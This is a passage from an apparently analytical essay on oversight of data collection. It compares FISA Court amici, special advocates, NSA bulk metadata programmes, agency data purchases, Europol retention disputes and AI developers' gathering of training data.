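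ODNI (2025) summarises the court's answers but not the amici's arguments. The court held that the ban applied only to data from certifications submitted in 2024 or later. The FBI's new rules covered older data too, so the court approved them. The protection for older data is weaker, because the government could ask the court to remove it without going back to Congress. The court ruled for the government on travel vetting.

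The amici raised travel vetting again in the drug trafficking case, which the court decided in February 2025. They warned that the broad new collection would probably expose much more information about Americans to the NSA's vetting staff. The court addressed this in its ruling, and the government further restricted sharing of that information. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cites this as evidence that the court and the government take amici seriously. It is good evidence that amici influence how agencies handle data, but the certification itself went ahead after the government amended other parts of the rules.

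An amicus's influence is harder to judge when only the result is public. FISA requires probable cause that a foreign agent uses each "facility" to be monitored, such as a telephone line. In March 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court adopted a new interpretation of that word and approved the surveillance. The amici were David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, and a former NSA computer scientist. In January 2025 the court again appointed an amicus, to consider a classified technique that the FBI wanted to use. The court refused to allow it because the government had not shown probable cause for each facility, according to ODNI (2025). Appointing an amicus therefore doesn't always lead to approval, but the amicus may have had no influence on the refusal.

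The public cannot read such details until the government releases the rulings. Baratta (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for reviewing and publishing them. The same official co-signs the Section 702 certifications, and so has a say in when the public can read the arguments against them.

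### Special advocates and privacy representatives abroad

Britain and Canada use special advocates mainly in cases where the government relies on secret evidence against a known person, for example to deport them. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997. Canada adopted a similar system in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a procedure in which nobody could answer the secret evidence on the person's behalf.

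Unlike an amicus, a special advocate defends a particular person's interests and can talk to that person before reading the secret file. After that, the two need permission to communicate. The advocate could read that the person met a terrorist in Lisbon on a certain day, for example, but be unable to ask where they were that day. In 2009 Britain's highest court eased this problem for people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements. It ruled that they must be told enough of the case against them to give their advocate useful instructions.

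The special advocate system can still work well. In 2009 a Canadian judge quashed the security certificate against Hassan Almrei, a Syrian who had spent more than seven years in detention, after special advocates challenged the secret evidence. But these cases involve one person and a file that an advocate can contest line by line. Special advocates do not routinely oppose British agencies' applications to keep bulk personal datasets.

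Sweden's arrangement is a better model for large collections. A special court must approve signals interception in advance, and the government appoints privacy representatives to appear before it. The representatives are current or former judges or practising lawyers who serve four-year terms. A representative attends every hearing unless the matter is too urgent, sees all the documents and may speak. The representative defends the public's interest in privacy in general, so the system works even when nobody can identify the people affected.

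In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights was largely satisfied with the approval stage of the Swedish system but still found a violation of the right to privacy, partly because Sweden lacked an effective way to review interception afterwards. Having an advocate at the approval stage therefore does not remove the need for later checks.

### Delay, capture and the appearance of a fair hearing

Governments worry that an advocate will slow urgent work. In 2018 the FISA Court took almost seven months to rule on the annual certifications, after extending its review so that amici could take part. Since 2024 it has had 60 days to rule when it appoints an amicus, instead of the usual 30, unless it finds extraordinary circumstances.

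The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court met that limit in 2025. The government submitted its certifications on 17 January, and the court appointed two amici four days later. They filed their brief on 11 February, the government replied on 20 February, and the court ruled on 18 March, the sixtieth day. Surveillance never had to stop, because the old certifications ran until 4 April. The time limit may now be a greater problem for the amici than for the agencies, because the amici had three weeks to write their brief while also working on the drug case.

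Critics also fear that amici will come to think like the agencies. Jeffress's record suggests that a former government lawyer can oppose the government effectively. Jennifer Daskal, who joined the list in 2026, has worked for both the Justice Department and Human Rights Watch. The method of appointment is more worrying than the amici's backgrounds, because the court chooses the amicus, sets the questions, decides the pay and can decline to appoint the same person again. There is no public evidence that judges punish troublesome amici, but fixed terms like Sweden's would remove the temptation to do so.

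A more fundamental objection is that an advocate can make a weak process look fair. Officials can say that an independent expert tested the programme, even if that expert could address only two questions and saw only the government's papers. Amici took part in the 2024 reviews while the FBI was still using the filter that left searches unrecorded, but Justice Department lawyers, not the amici, had discovered the filter. An amicus with the same limited access would probably miss the next problem of this kind too.

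That is a good reason to give amici better access rather than abolish them. Even with limited access, the amici of 2018 obtained the rule requiring written reasons. A court that heard only the government would be no more likely to discover hidden problems, and it would also miss the amici's legal arguments.

### Who argues against AI developers

Nobody has the job of opposing a developer's plan to collect training data. Several groups oppose such plans anyway, but most of them learn about the plans late.

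Class-action lawyers usually act after a developer has copied the work. Authors sued Meta nine months after it downloaded LibGen, the pirated library, and learned the details only during the lawsuit. Collecting societies, which manage rights for musicians and authors, can refuse a licence beforehand if a developer asks for one. If the developer doesn't ask, they may have to infer the copying from a model's answers, as the German society GEMA did with song lyrics before it sued OpenAI in November 2024.

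Privacy groups can sometimes act earlier. Meta had told users that it planned to train on Europeans' posts, so Noyb was able to file its complaints roughly three weeks before the training was due to start.

Internal reviewers hear of a plan first but have the least independence, as Meta's decision to use LibGen showed. European law gives data protection officers somewhat more protection. A company must involve its officer in good time and may not dismiss them for doing their job, but it can reject their advice.

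Under the GDPR, companies assessing a risky use of data must seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, but only "where appropriate", and the company decides when that is. In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo suggested that companies create boards to review projects involving consumers' data, modelled on the ethics committees that review medical research. These boards would still belong to the companies. In 2019 Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed data trusts, whose trustees would bargain with companies, but only on behalf of people who had placed their data rights in the trust.

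### An illustrative case: training on users' conversations

The following case and its figures are imaginary. A developer wants to train its next model on 500 million chatbot conversations from 30 million people. Users who object can switch off a setting. The country already requires a permit to train on private collections, and now adds an advocate to argue against collection.

If the developer wants to train on private conversations from more than 100,000 people, it must file its plan before it copies anything into its training systems. This applies even if it originally stored the conversations for another purpose, and regardless of its own opinion of the risk.

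An independent office appoints a lawyer from a standing panel within three days, with an engineer to help. The lawyer represents both the users and the people they write about. If the nurse who wrote the essay on night shifts tells the chatbot about a colleague's drinking, the nurse can change the setting, but the colleague doesn't know the conversation exists.

The advocate receives the developer's risk assessment, conversation samples with names removed, tests of its privacy filters, the results of its training experiments and any written objections from its staff. These objections correspond to the favourable evidence that Lee and Welch want amici to see. The advocate may question engineers and raise any relevant issue, not only those the decision-maker has listed. Trade secrets stay confidential, but the developer publishes a summary that the advocate can discuss with users' groups. No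 intelligence source is at risk, so the advocate does not need the restrictions that special advocates face.

The advocate finds that 5 per cent of the conversations, or 25 million, concern health. The developer's filter removes 96 per cent of these, leaving one million. In the experiments, training on all the conversations raises the model's test score by 2.0 points, while training only on conversations from the six million users who have expressly agreed raises it by 1.6 points. The advocate argues that the developer can get four fifths of the improvement without using the other 24 million people's conversations.

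The developer replies that people who agree to have their conversations used for training are not typical users. Few of them write in smaller languages, the developer argues, so a model trained only on their conversations would serve speakers of those languages badly. This is a serious argument, and an advocate who ignored it would be of little use to the decision-maker.

The advocate files a brief by day 30, the developer answers by day 40, and the decision follows by day 60. The deadlines pause if the developer withholds documents, so that it gains nothing by delaying.

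In Europe, the data protection regulator could decide whether to allow such a plan. The United States would need to give some agency the power to refuse one in advance. In this case, the regulator requires express consent for most conversations. It makes an exception for those in smaller languages if the developer first removes names and all conversations about health. It also orders the developer to delete its training copies after a year.

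The developer can appeal to a court. An American advocate would face the same constitutional obstacle that an amicus does, but a users' group could appeal on behalf of a named user whose conversations the developer wanted. Europeans can already challenge a regulator's binding decisions that concern them, and nonprofit groups can represent them. The regulator would have to publish its reasons promptly for either route to be useful.

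**Funding.** Frontier developers pay a levy to the independent office, which pays advocates a fixed daily rate whatever the result. Two lawyers and an engineer working for 60 calendar days (about 43 working days) would cost about $387,000 at $3,000 a day each. That would not be a serious burden for a large developer.

The advocate, like the permit itself, would be much less useful for a general crawl of the web. The advocate also could not oppose a plan that the developer never filed. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared conversations in the training data, and the law would have to leave a developer worse off for failing to file than for losing the case.

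## How organisations get round limits on data

An organisation can get round a limit on data without breaking it. Its lawyers can interpret the law more broadly. It can also buy the data instead of demanding it, collect similar data under different rules, or persuade legislators to change the law. Any of these may be legitimate, and some limits should be removed. But safeguards usually apply to one way of obtaining data, so they may no longer apply when an organisation finds another way.

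### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every phone call

The NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in late 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The records included the numbers, date and length of each call, but not what anyone said. President George W. Bush authorised the collection every 30 to 45 days without court approval, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014).

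In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA was also intercepting the content of international calls and emails. It did not mention the phone records, but reporters at *USA Today* were investigating them, and the phone companies became concerned about supplying them. The government therefore looked for a way to get a court order compelling the companies to keep supplying the records.

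The US government chose a law on business records as its basis for collecting the whole country's calling records. The original 1998 version let the FBI obtain records from only four kinds of business, such as vehicle rental firms, and required specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 extended the law to "any tangible things" and dropped the requirement for specific facts. In March 2006 Congress added a condition that the FBI show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Nobody mentioned in the public debate that government lawyers were planning to use the law to collect calling records in bulk.

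The lawyers applied to the FISA Court that May. They conceded that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. But the NSA wanted to find unknown terrorists by tracing chains of calls, which it could do only if it already held the records. The lawyers argued that all the records were relevant because the method needed all of them.

The application relied heavily on the court's 2004 decision to approve the bulk collection of internet metadata. That approval covered only certain channels relatively likely to carry messages of interest. The lawyers did not discuss whether this difference from their own request mattered. They also did not discuss a privacy law that bars phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which do not include orders under Section 215.

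Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on 24 May 2006. His ten-page order set out rules for handling the records but came with no opinion explaining why the law allowed the collection. The court issued its first such opinion in August 2013, after the programme became public.

Under Howard's rules, analysts could start a search only from a phone number they reasonably suspected was linked to a terrorist organisation. They could then follow its contacts for three steps. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach 100 numbers at the first step, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. Real contacts overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but suspicion of one number could still expose the records of a great many people.

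In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA had been breaking the suspicion rule every day. An automated "alert list" compared incoming phone records with nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met the rule's standard. The NSA had built the system before the court was involved and kept it running. It said it had read the rules as covering only "archived" data, not records on their way into the database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The FBI's unlogged filter later depended on a similarly narrow idea of what counts as a search.

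Further checks turned up a second automated tool that broke the rule, as well as improper searches by analysts. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realising it. The NSA's director told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no evidence of bad faith and blamed the programme's complexity and size.

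Walton wrote that he was no longer confident that the government was doing its utmost to comply. He still let the collection continue, because officials had repeatedly told the court that it was vital to national security. For a time, the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it wanted to search. The court later adopted more detailed rules and let designated NSA officials approve searches again.

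On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. It required the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls within the United States or between the United States and abroad. In January 2014 President Obama limited searches to two steps and required a judge to approve each starting number. In the example above, dropping the third step would cut the number of phone numbers a search reached from about a million to about 10,000.

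### The appeal ruling and the programme's value

The New York appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme was unlawful. By then, the FISA Court had renewed it 41 times. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, Lynch (2015) wrote for the appeals court that the government's idea of relevance was "unprecedented and unwarranted".

Lynch reasoned that a record has to be relevant to something in particular. The statute required an "authorized investigation" and excluded threat assessments, which the FBI can open without any factual basis. The government had not connected the records to any specific investigation and was storing them in case a future one needed them. That is even further from an investigation than a threat assessment is.

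The government's best precedents were broad subpoenas that other courts had upheld. In one case, investigators had obtained more than two years of Western Union money order applications for amounts over $1,000 from an office in Kansas City. Lynch replied that such subpoenas were limited to a particular inquiry or period, whereas the phone companies had to supply new records every day indefinitely. His own court had once narrowed a subpoena for the contents of three filing cabinets. He also pointed out that the government's argument would apply equally to other sets of records, since almost any of them might prove useful to some later inquiry.

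The judges did not order an immediate halt, because Congress was already debating the programme. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215 after a six-month transition. The FISA Court let the collection continue during that time. It stopped on 28 November 2015, when analysts also lost access to the old records, according to a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2015). The NSA asked to keep using the old records for technical tests for another three months, and had to preserve some for lawsuits.

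The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied classified material and could not identify any threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

The records sometimes provided extra leads about known suspects or helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board thought the leads largely duplicated the FBI's own work. It accepted that ruling out a connection saved investigators' time, but questioned whether that could justify collecting everyone's records. Two of the five members dissented from its conclusion that the programme was unlawful.

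Under the new law, phone companies kept the records and the NSA obtained only those connected with approved search terms. The data collected this way also had repeated errors. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the programme had cost more than $100 million over three years and was dormant.

For years the judges relied on officials' assurances about the programme's value, which nobody outside the government had tested. A regulator should therefore be wary when a developer says it needs a dataset, especially if the developer could have measured the benefit and did not.

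### Fair use as a broad reading

Developers also depend on a broad reading of the fair use test that Congress wrote into American copyright law in 1976. Judges must consider four things: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Developers argue that copying whole books for training is fair because the model learns patterns from them and produces something new.

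AI developers often cite a 2015 decision by the New York appeals court, which let Google scan millions of books for a search engine that displayed short extracts. The search engine helped readers find books, while a language model can write text that competes with them. In 2006 the government's lawyers could rely on the internet-metadata decision without discussing how their programme differed, but a developer's lawyers have opponents who will raise such differences if they don't.

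Some of the reasoning is also similar. OpenAI told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. The NSA had argued that it was entitled to all the records because its method required them. In both cases the organisation chose the method, then used the method's need for data to justify its claim to the data.

American judges have disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool for lawyers. In June Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta.

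The comparison with the phone records fails because the government's reading of "relevant" was secret, so phone customers could not challenge it and Congress could not openly debate it. Developers argue for fair use in published briefs, authors respond, and higher courts can correct the result. The courts may accept or reject a company's contested reading of the law, but the company has not misled anyone merely by adopting it.

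Developers have been much more secretive about which data they use than about their legal argument for using it, as Meta was with LibGen. Requiring developers to disclose their sources would therefore help more than discouraging ambitious legal arguments. But even an argument made openly takes years to settle, and a developer can train several generations of models in that time.

### Buying what an agency may not demand

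In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location history. Many phone apps also record where people go, and data brokers sell that information. Agencies have argued that they need no warrant to buy data that a broker sells willingly. If the Chicago sister had installed a weather app that recorded her location, an agency might be able to buy her movements from a broker without the warrant it would need to get them from her phone company.

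A group of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence examined such purchases in a January 2022 report, which the government published in June 2023. Meyer (2023), in *U.S. intelligence can snoop on Americans too easily*, quotes their warning that commercial data now includes information on "nearly everyone". Some of it was so sensitive that agencies could once have obtained it, if at all, only by targeting a particular person, and only if they already had grounds to do so. The advisers also thought the data very useful and did not want agencies to stop buying it. They recommended first finding out which agencies were buying what, which suggests that nobody had a complete list, and then setting new rules for acquiring and using the data, with extra protection for the most sensitive kinds.

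European overseers are often no better informed. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, surveyed intelligence oversight practitioners from eleven democracies, including Canada and the United States. All but one delegation said that nobody told them when an agency signed a new contract for data. None had binding power to delay or block a contract. Most could inspect how agencies shared data with partners, but none reported having inspected the sharing of bought data.

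The overseers' answers about notice of contracts mean that an agency can acquire a large dataset without anyone outside it having a chance to object. Interface wants tighter regulation, and overseers who want more power may emphasise what they lack, but whether they receive notice is a simple factual question.

Norway's oversight committee has criticised the country's intelligence service several times for buying metadata from companies. It concluded that the purchases were unlawful because they had no clear legal basis. The defence ministry indicated that the service now follows the same procedures for such purchases as for openly available information. Those procedures put some rules on purchased data, but they treat material that people never published as if it were public. Britain's Part 7A also has lighter rules for some data, but a judge normally has to approve the decision to classify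 data that way.

The Dutch oversight body found that the country's intelligence services relied much more on purchased data in 2024 than in 2018. It also reported that they had acquired datasets with tens of millions of items, mostly from the internal systems of companies and institutions. Interface cites these datasets as an example of data that can come from illegal leaks. In Hungary, journalists and researchers found that at least three intelligence services had used Webloc, a tool that tracks phones through advertising data, since 2022. The services also explored building a similar system themselves.

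An agency using a tool like Webloc may never hold the data. Interface distinguishes between agencies that copy a dataset to their own computers and agencies that search it on the seller's computers. Retention limits and deletion duties work poorly in the second case, because the agency may be unable to make the seller delete anything. An inspector who examines only the agency's computers could also miss the searches. Interface therefore wants overseers to have an inventory of both the databases that agencies hold and the outside databases they can search.

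Agencies can also use purchased data to train models, as Anderson noted in his review of the British rules. A contract may limit what they do with commercial models. Interface quotes a clause that prohibits intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information. A supplier can thus restrict something that legislation permits. But the word "intentionally" may allow incidental collection, and people under surveillance generally cannot enforce a contract between a company and a government.

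### Intermediaries and scrapers

Some organisations that supply data to AI developers have legal rights that the developers lack. In 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, published a list of more than five billion web images with captions. Stability AI, which had helped pay for this work, used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion. A photographer sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while preparing the list. In September 2024 a Hamburg court dismissed his claim because German law lets non-commercial researchers copy works for automated analysis. The judges considered it irrelevant that companies could also use the published list.

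Critics call this data laundering. That term is too harsh for LAION, which published its list openly for academics as well as companies. But the case shows how a research exception can contribute to a commercial product.

Organisations can also get restricted data less openly, by buying it from scraping companies. Reddit, a discussion site that sells licences for its users' posts, sued the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping businesses in October 2025. It alleged that the scrapers had evaded technical barriers to copy Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity had bought data from at least one of them. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's search engine could find, and that Perplexity produced the post's contents within hours. Perplexity denied wrongdoing. If the allegations are correct, Reddit's block on crawlers did little to protect posts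 once a search engine had copied them.

Buying data gives a developer less legal protection than it gives an agency. The warrant requirement restricts how the state obtains information, so it may not apply when a broker sells that information willingly. Copyright restricts copying, and a developer makes its own copies during training, so it needs a licence or a defence for them, whoever supplied the files. The GDPR also requires the developer to have a legal basis for processing personal data, even if it bought the data.

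An intermediary can still make a developer harder to hold to account. The developer may truthfully say that it doesn't know how the vendor obtained the nurse's essay. If the vendor falsely promised that it held the necessary rights, the developer can sue for its losses, but that doesn't help the nurse, whose essay has already influenced the weights. A developer's manifest should therefore give more than the vendor's name as the origin of a file. If the vendor refuses to reveal the source, a regulator could forbid the developer to use the collection.

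### The internet-metadata programme

In 2001, the NSA began collecting internet metadata, such as who emailed whom, alongside phone records. In 2004, the Justice Department questioned the legality of the internet collection, and senior officials threatened to resign. Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata that March. In July, the FISA Court allowed it to resume under a law written for devices that record the numbers dialled from a telephone.

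Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly accepted that only a very small percentage of the data would be directly relevant to an investigation. She approved the collection because the NSA needed a large amount of data to find that small part, but she limited collection to selected channels and searches to two steps. The NSA broke the court's restrictions and suspended the programme after the violations became known in 2009. It restarted the programme in mid-2010 and ended it in December 2011.

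When the programme became public in 2013, the government gave an incomplete explanation, saying it had stopped for "operational and resource reasons". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's explanation, that the NSA had found the programme's value to be limited, was also incomplete. *File Says N.S.A. Found Way to Replace Email Program* (Savage, 2015) describes a report by the NSA's inspector general that *The New York Times* later sued to obtain. The report listed four reasons for ending the programme, three of which the government blacked out. The remaining reason was that "other authorities can satisfy certain foreign intelligence requirements" that the programme had been designed to meet.

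One of those authorities was Section 702, and the other covered bulk collection abroad, which is largely outside FISA and the court's supervision. Messages between Americans often travel through foreign cables, so collection abroad includes them. The NSA had long barred its analysts from using Americans' data from this source, but it changed that rule in November 2010, thirteen months before it ended the domestic programme. Timothy Edgar, a former privacy official in the Bush and Obama administrations, told Savage that after the change the domestic collection was no longer worth the effort, partly because of the court's restrictions.

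The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the Special Study of NSA's Purge of Pen Register* (2016) records that, before its authority expired on 9 December 2011, the agency destroyed all the bulk metadata in the systems and backups it had disclosed. An auditor who examined only this programme would therefore have found full compliance, even though analysts could still study Americans' email contacts using data from other sources.

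The replacement may have been incomplete. The inspector general wrote of "certain" requirements, and the three hidden reasons could have mattered more. But a judge's restrictions are weaker if an agency can get similar data without going to the judge, so oversight has to cover every source of that kind of data. In this case, the change that mattered most for Americans was an internal rule about using data from abroad, which the agency adopted in secret.

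### New terms of service

A developer can also change its basis for collecting data. If authors and websites object to its crawlers, it can train on what its customers write, relying on terms of service it drafted.

Anthropic's change to its consumer terms in August 2025 is a clear example. Until then, it generally did not train on consumers' conversations unless they chose to submit them. It then asked existing users to accept new terms and decide whether to allow training, in a pop-up with the training option already switched on. To keep using Claude, they had to choose by 8 October. The setting applied to new conversations and to old ones that users resumed, but not to services under the company's commercial terms, such as those for businesses and software developers.

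Anthropic justified keeping conversations for five years if users allowed training by saying that models take 18 to 24 months to develop and that consistent data makes training more stable. It also wanted the data to help it detect misuse. Development time is a convincing reason to keep data for about two years, but five years is long enough to develop at least two successive models. The longer period therefore has to depend largely on detecting misuse or on the data's value for future models.

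Users can change the setting later, and deleted conversations are not available for future training. But users cannot reverse an early choice, perhaps made by clicking through a notice, for models the company has already trained.

This is much more open than the NSA's rule change of 2010, because the company told each user and offered a choice. The default setting still matters. If one user in ten changed the default, then out of ten million users the company would get conversations from nine million with training on by default, and from one million with it off. The real proportion is unknown, but the company chooses the default and has an interest in choosing the one that brings in more data.

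Other companies have been less open. In September 2024 journalists reported that LinkedIn had begun using members' posts to train AI before updating its privacy policy. In 2023 Zoom, the video-call company, adopted terms that seemed to allow training on customers' calls. After a public outcry, it promised not to use their audio, video or chats for training. Customers could put pressure on Zoom because they could read the new terms and move to a competitor, but leaving LinkedIn is harder for someone whose professional contacts are all there.

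The US Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that a company might break the law if it quietly changed its terms to allow AI training on data it had collected under earlier promises. A developer has a stronger case when it applies new terms only to new conversations and clearly asks users to agree to them.

### Europol's data and the law of June 2022

Europol, the European Union's police agency, analyses data that national police forces send to it. Under its 2016 rules, it could process personal data only about people in certain categories, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. But police also sent very large collections of data from seized devices and intercepted communications, and Europol could not tell in advance whose data they contained. The Belgian trade publication Computable, citing *The Guardian*, reported that Europol held at least four petabytes of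 data.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry in 2019 and admonished Europol in September 2020. Europol restricted access to the unsorted data, labelled it and began quarterly reviews, but would not set a time limit for sorting. In March 2021 it proposed keeping the data for "as long as is necessary and proportionate" to support an investigation. The EDPS noted that this would let staff take years to sort a dataset and return to it whenever a new lead appeared.

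In July 2021 the Supervisor proposed a six-month limit. Europol answered that complex investigations needed longer, and that new information could connect a criminal to someone who had seemed irrelevant. This argument is serious, because criminal networks often operate for more than ten years, but it would also justify keeping data about innocent people for ten years in case they proved to be connected with a crime.

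By then, EU legislators were considering a European Commission proposal from December 2020 to give Europol wider powers. In October 2021 Europol asked the Supervisor to postpone any deletion order until the new law was in force. In the meantime it offered a limit of twelve months, with a possible six-month extension, but no fixed limit for data from specific investigations it was supporting.

Without waiting for the law to be amended, the Supervisor ordered Europol on 3 January 2022 to sort new data within six months or erase it, and gave it a year to do the same with data it already held. The amended law came into force on 28 June 2022. It allowed member states to retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had already sent. Europol could therefore go on using data that the order would have required it to erase by 4 January 2023.

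The legislators had reasons for the change. A 2025 evaluation published by the Council of the European Union describes the old law as no longer fit for purpose, because criminals now exploit digital technology and police need to analyse large datasets across borders. The proposal also predated the deletion order, and legislators are entitled to decide that a supervisor is enforcing a bad rule. Canada's dataset law likewise widened an agency's powers after a court found a breach.

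The EDPS (2022) objected mainly to the retroactive provisions. People whose data went to Europol under the old law could have expected it to erase anything it could not connect with crime. The EDPS also feared that other agencies would learn to wait for legislators to cancel an order. Europol had asked in October 2021 for enforcement to wait for the new law, which supports that concern.

The Supervisor asked the EU courts in September 2022 to annul the provisions. The General Court dismissed the action a year later, holding that they did not directly affect his own legal situation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Order of the General Court in Case T-578/22*, 2023). He appealed, arguing partly that he had a right to an effective remedy (Riehle, in *AG*, 2025). In May 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the higher court, recommended setting the dismissal aside (MLex, *EU data watchdog's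 appeal on its powers should be admissible*, 2025). That opinion was not binding and concerned the Supervisor's right to bring the case. Neither the opinion nor the dismissal settled whether legislators may override a supervisor's order in this way.

During the same dispute, Europol was trying to use police data to train AI. In 2020 police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and obtained more than 60 million message exchanges, more than any team of analysts could read. Solomon, an investigative news outlet, found internal documents from late 2020 that describe plans to train seven machine-learning models to flag suspicious conversations.

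The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Opinion on a Prior Consultation Requested by Europol* (2022) shows that Europol asked for advice in October 2020, including on the legal basis for machine learning models. In June 2021 Europol adopted its own policy, *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021). Ten of the Supervisor's inspectors visited Europol's headquarters that September to examine the project. According to Computer Weekly, Europol paused development of the models after the Supervisor intervened.

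The new law also expanded Europol's powers to use AI. The agency's wider plans continued, and in May 2025 the Supervisor published a summary of his opinion on a proposed "Machine Learning Toolbox" (EDPS's *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's 'Machine Learning Toolbox'* (2025)). Oversight had paused one project and given the Supervisor a say in later ones, but Europol still had the same reason to want the data.

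### When developers ask for a new law

Developers also ask governments to settle legal disputes in their favour. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to protect training on copyrighted works as fair use, and warned that American companies would otherwise lose the AI race to China. In November the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to build AI. The European Data Protection Board had already accepted that they sometimes can, but the amendment would make it harder for a court or regulator to reject the argument in general.

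Authors and privacy groups can oppose such proposals before they become law, which the phone customers whose records the NSA collected could not do in 2006. Their position would be much weaker if a new law also excused past training. A developer that expected such a law would have good reason to collect everything it could while the old rules still applied.

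## Legislatures, expiry dates and public disclosure

Legislators write the rules for intelligence agencies, approve their budgets and can end a programme by letting its legal basis expire. To use these powers well, they need to know what the agencies are doing, but most of what they know comes from the agencies themselves.

### Why legislators often don't know

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for violations on their own initiative by holding hearings, reading reports and inspecting samples of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations and complain, and they step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms. On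 patrol, legislators spend much of their time examining conduct nobody minds, whereas a complaint points to a problem that some voters care about, and the complainant has already done much of the work of finding it.

Fire alarms depend on people knowing what an agency has done to them. A farmer who receives an unfair fine can call his representative, but the shipping clerk's sister in Chicago can't complain that an FBI agent has read her emails, because nobody tells her. Secrecy therefore leaves legislators mainly with patrols, which take more of their time and win them fewer votes.

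Email companies could contest the government's directives on their customers' behalf. In a letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) doubted that they would, because large technology companies were trying to win the administration's favour and outsiders could not see whether they had resisted.

Legislators also find it difficult to monitor secret programmes. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the surveillance that President Bush had authorised after the September 11 attacks. Rockefeller was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand, "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", and kept a sealed copy of the letter. When the surveillance became public in 2005, Bush defended it partly by pointing out that congressional leaders had been briefed more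 than a dozen times.

Members outside the intelligence committees usually know less than those on them. In 2011, before Congress renewed the law behind the phone-records programme, the Justice Department sent the committees a classified description of the programme for all members to read. The House committee did not pass it on, so many representatives voted without a chance to see it.

Legislators who know about a secret programme may be unable to say so. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records and had sent Clapper the question a day earlier, but he could not correct the answer without revealing classified information. Clapper later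 apologised for what he called a clearly erroneous answer.

In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee must send its reports to the prime minister before publishing them, which gives the government influence over when the public sees them. The committee submitted a report on Russian interference in October 2019 but could not publish it until July 2020, well after a general election.

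### How Section 702 lapsed

Congress had set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. In March the FISA Court approved another year of collection but found fault with the agencies' search tools, and in April the Justice Department gave Congress the classified ruling. Senator Wyden complained that many members had been "left in the dark" about the ruling. He also warned that several administrations had relied on a secret legal interpretation that affected Americans' privacy. He left a classified letter about the interpretation in a secure House office, where members and cleared staff could read it.

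Representative Thomas Massie read both documents and said the Constitution required him to vote against renewal, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). Massie had long criticised the programme, so his vote is weak evidence that reading the documents changes minds. But members who didn't visit the secure office had to vote without knowing what the court had found.

The White House wanted to extend the law for 18 months without changes. An attempt to renew it just before the April deadline failed, and Congress passed a short extension. On 30 April a three-year renewal also failed, after the Senate majority leader refused to support a version that included an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. The House then voted 261 to 111 to extend the law for another 45 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*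 (2026).

Wyden had agreed to the 45 days in exchange for a letter from the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner. In it, they told the administration that they expected it to publish the ruling within 15 days. The letter was not binding, and the administration did not publish the ruling.

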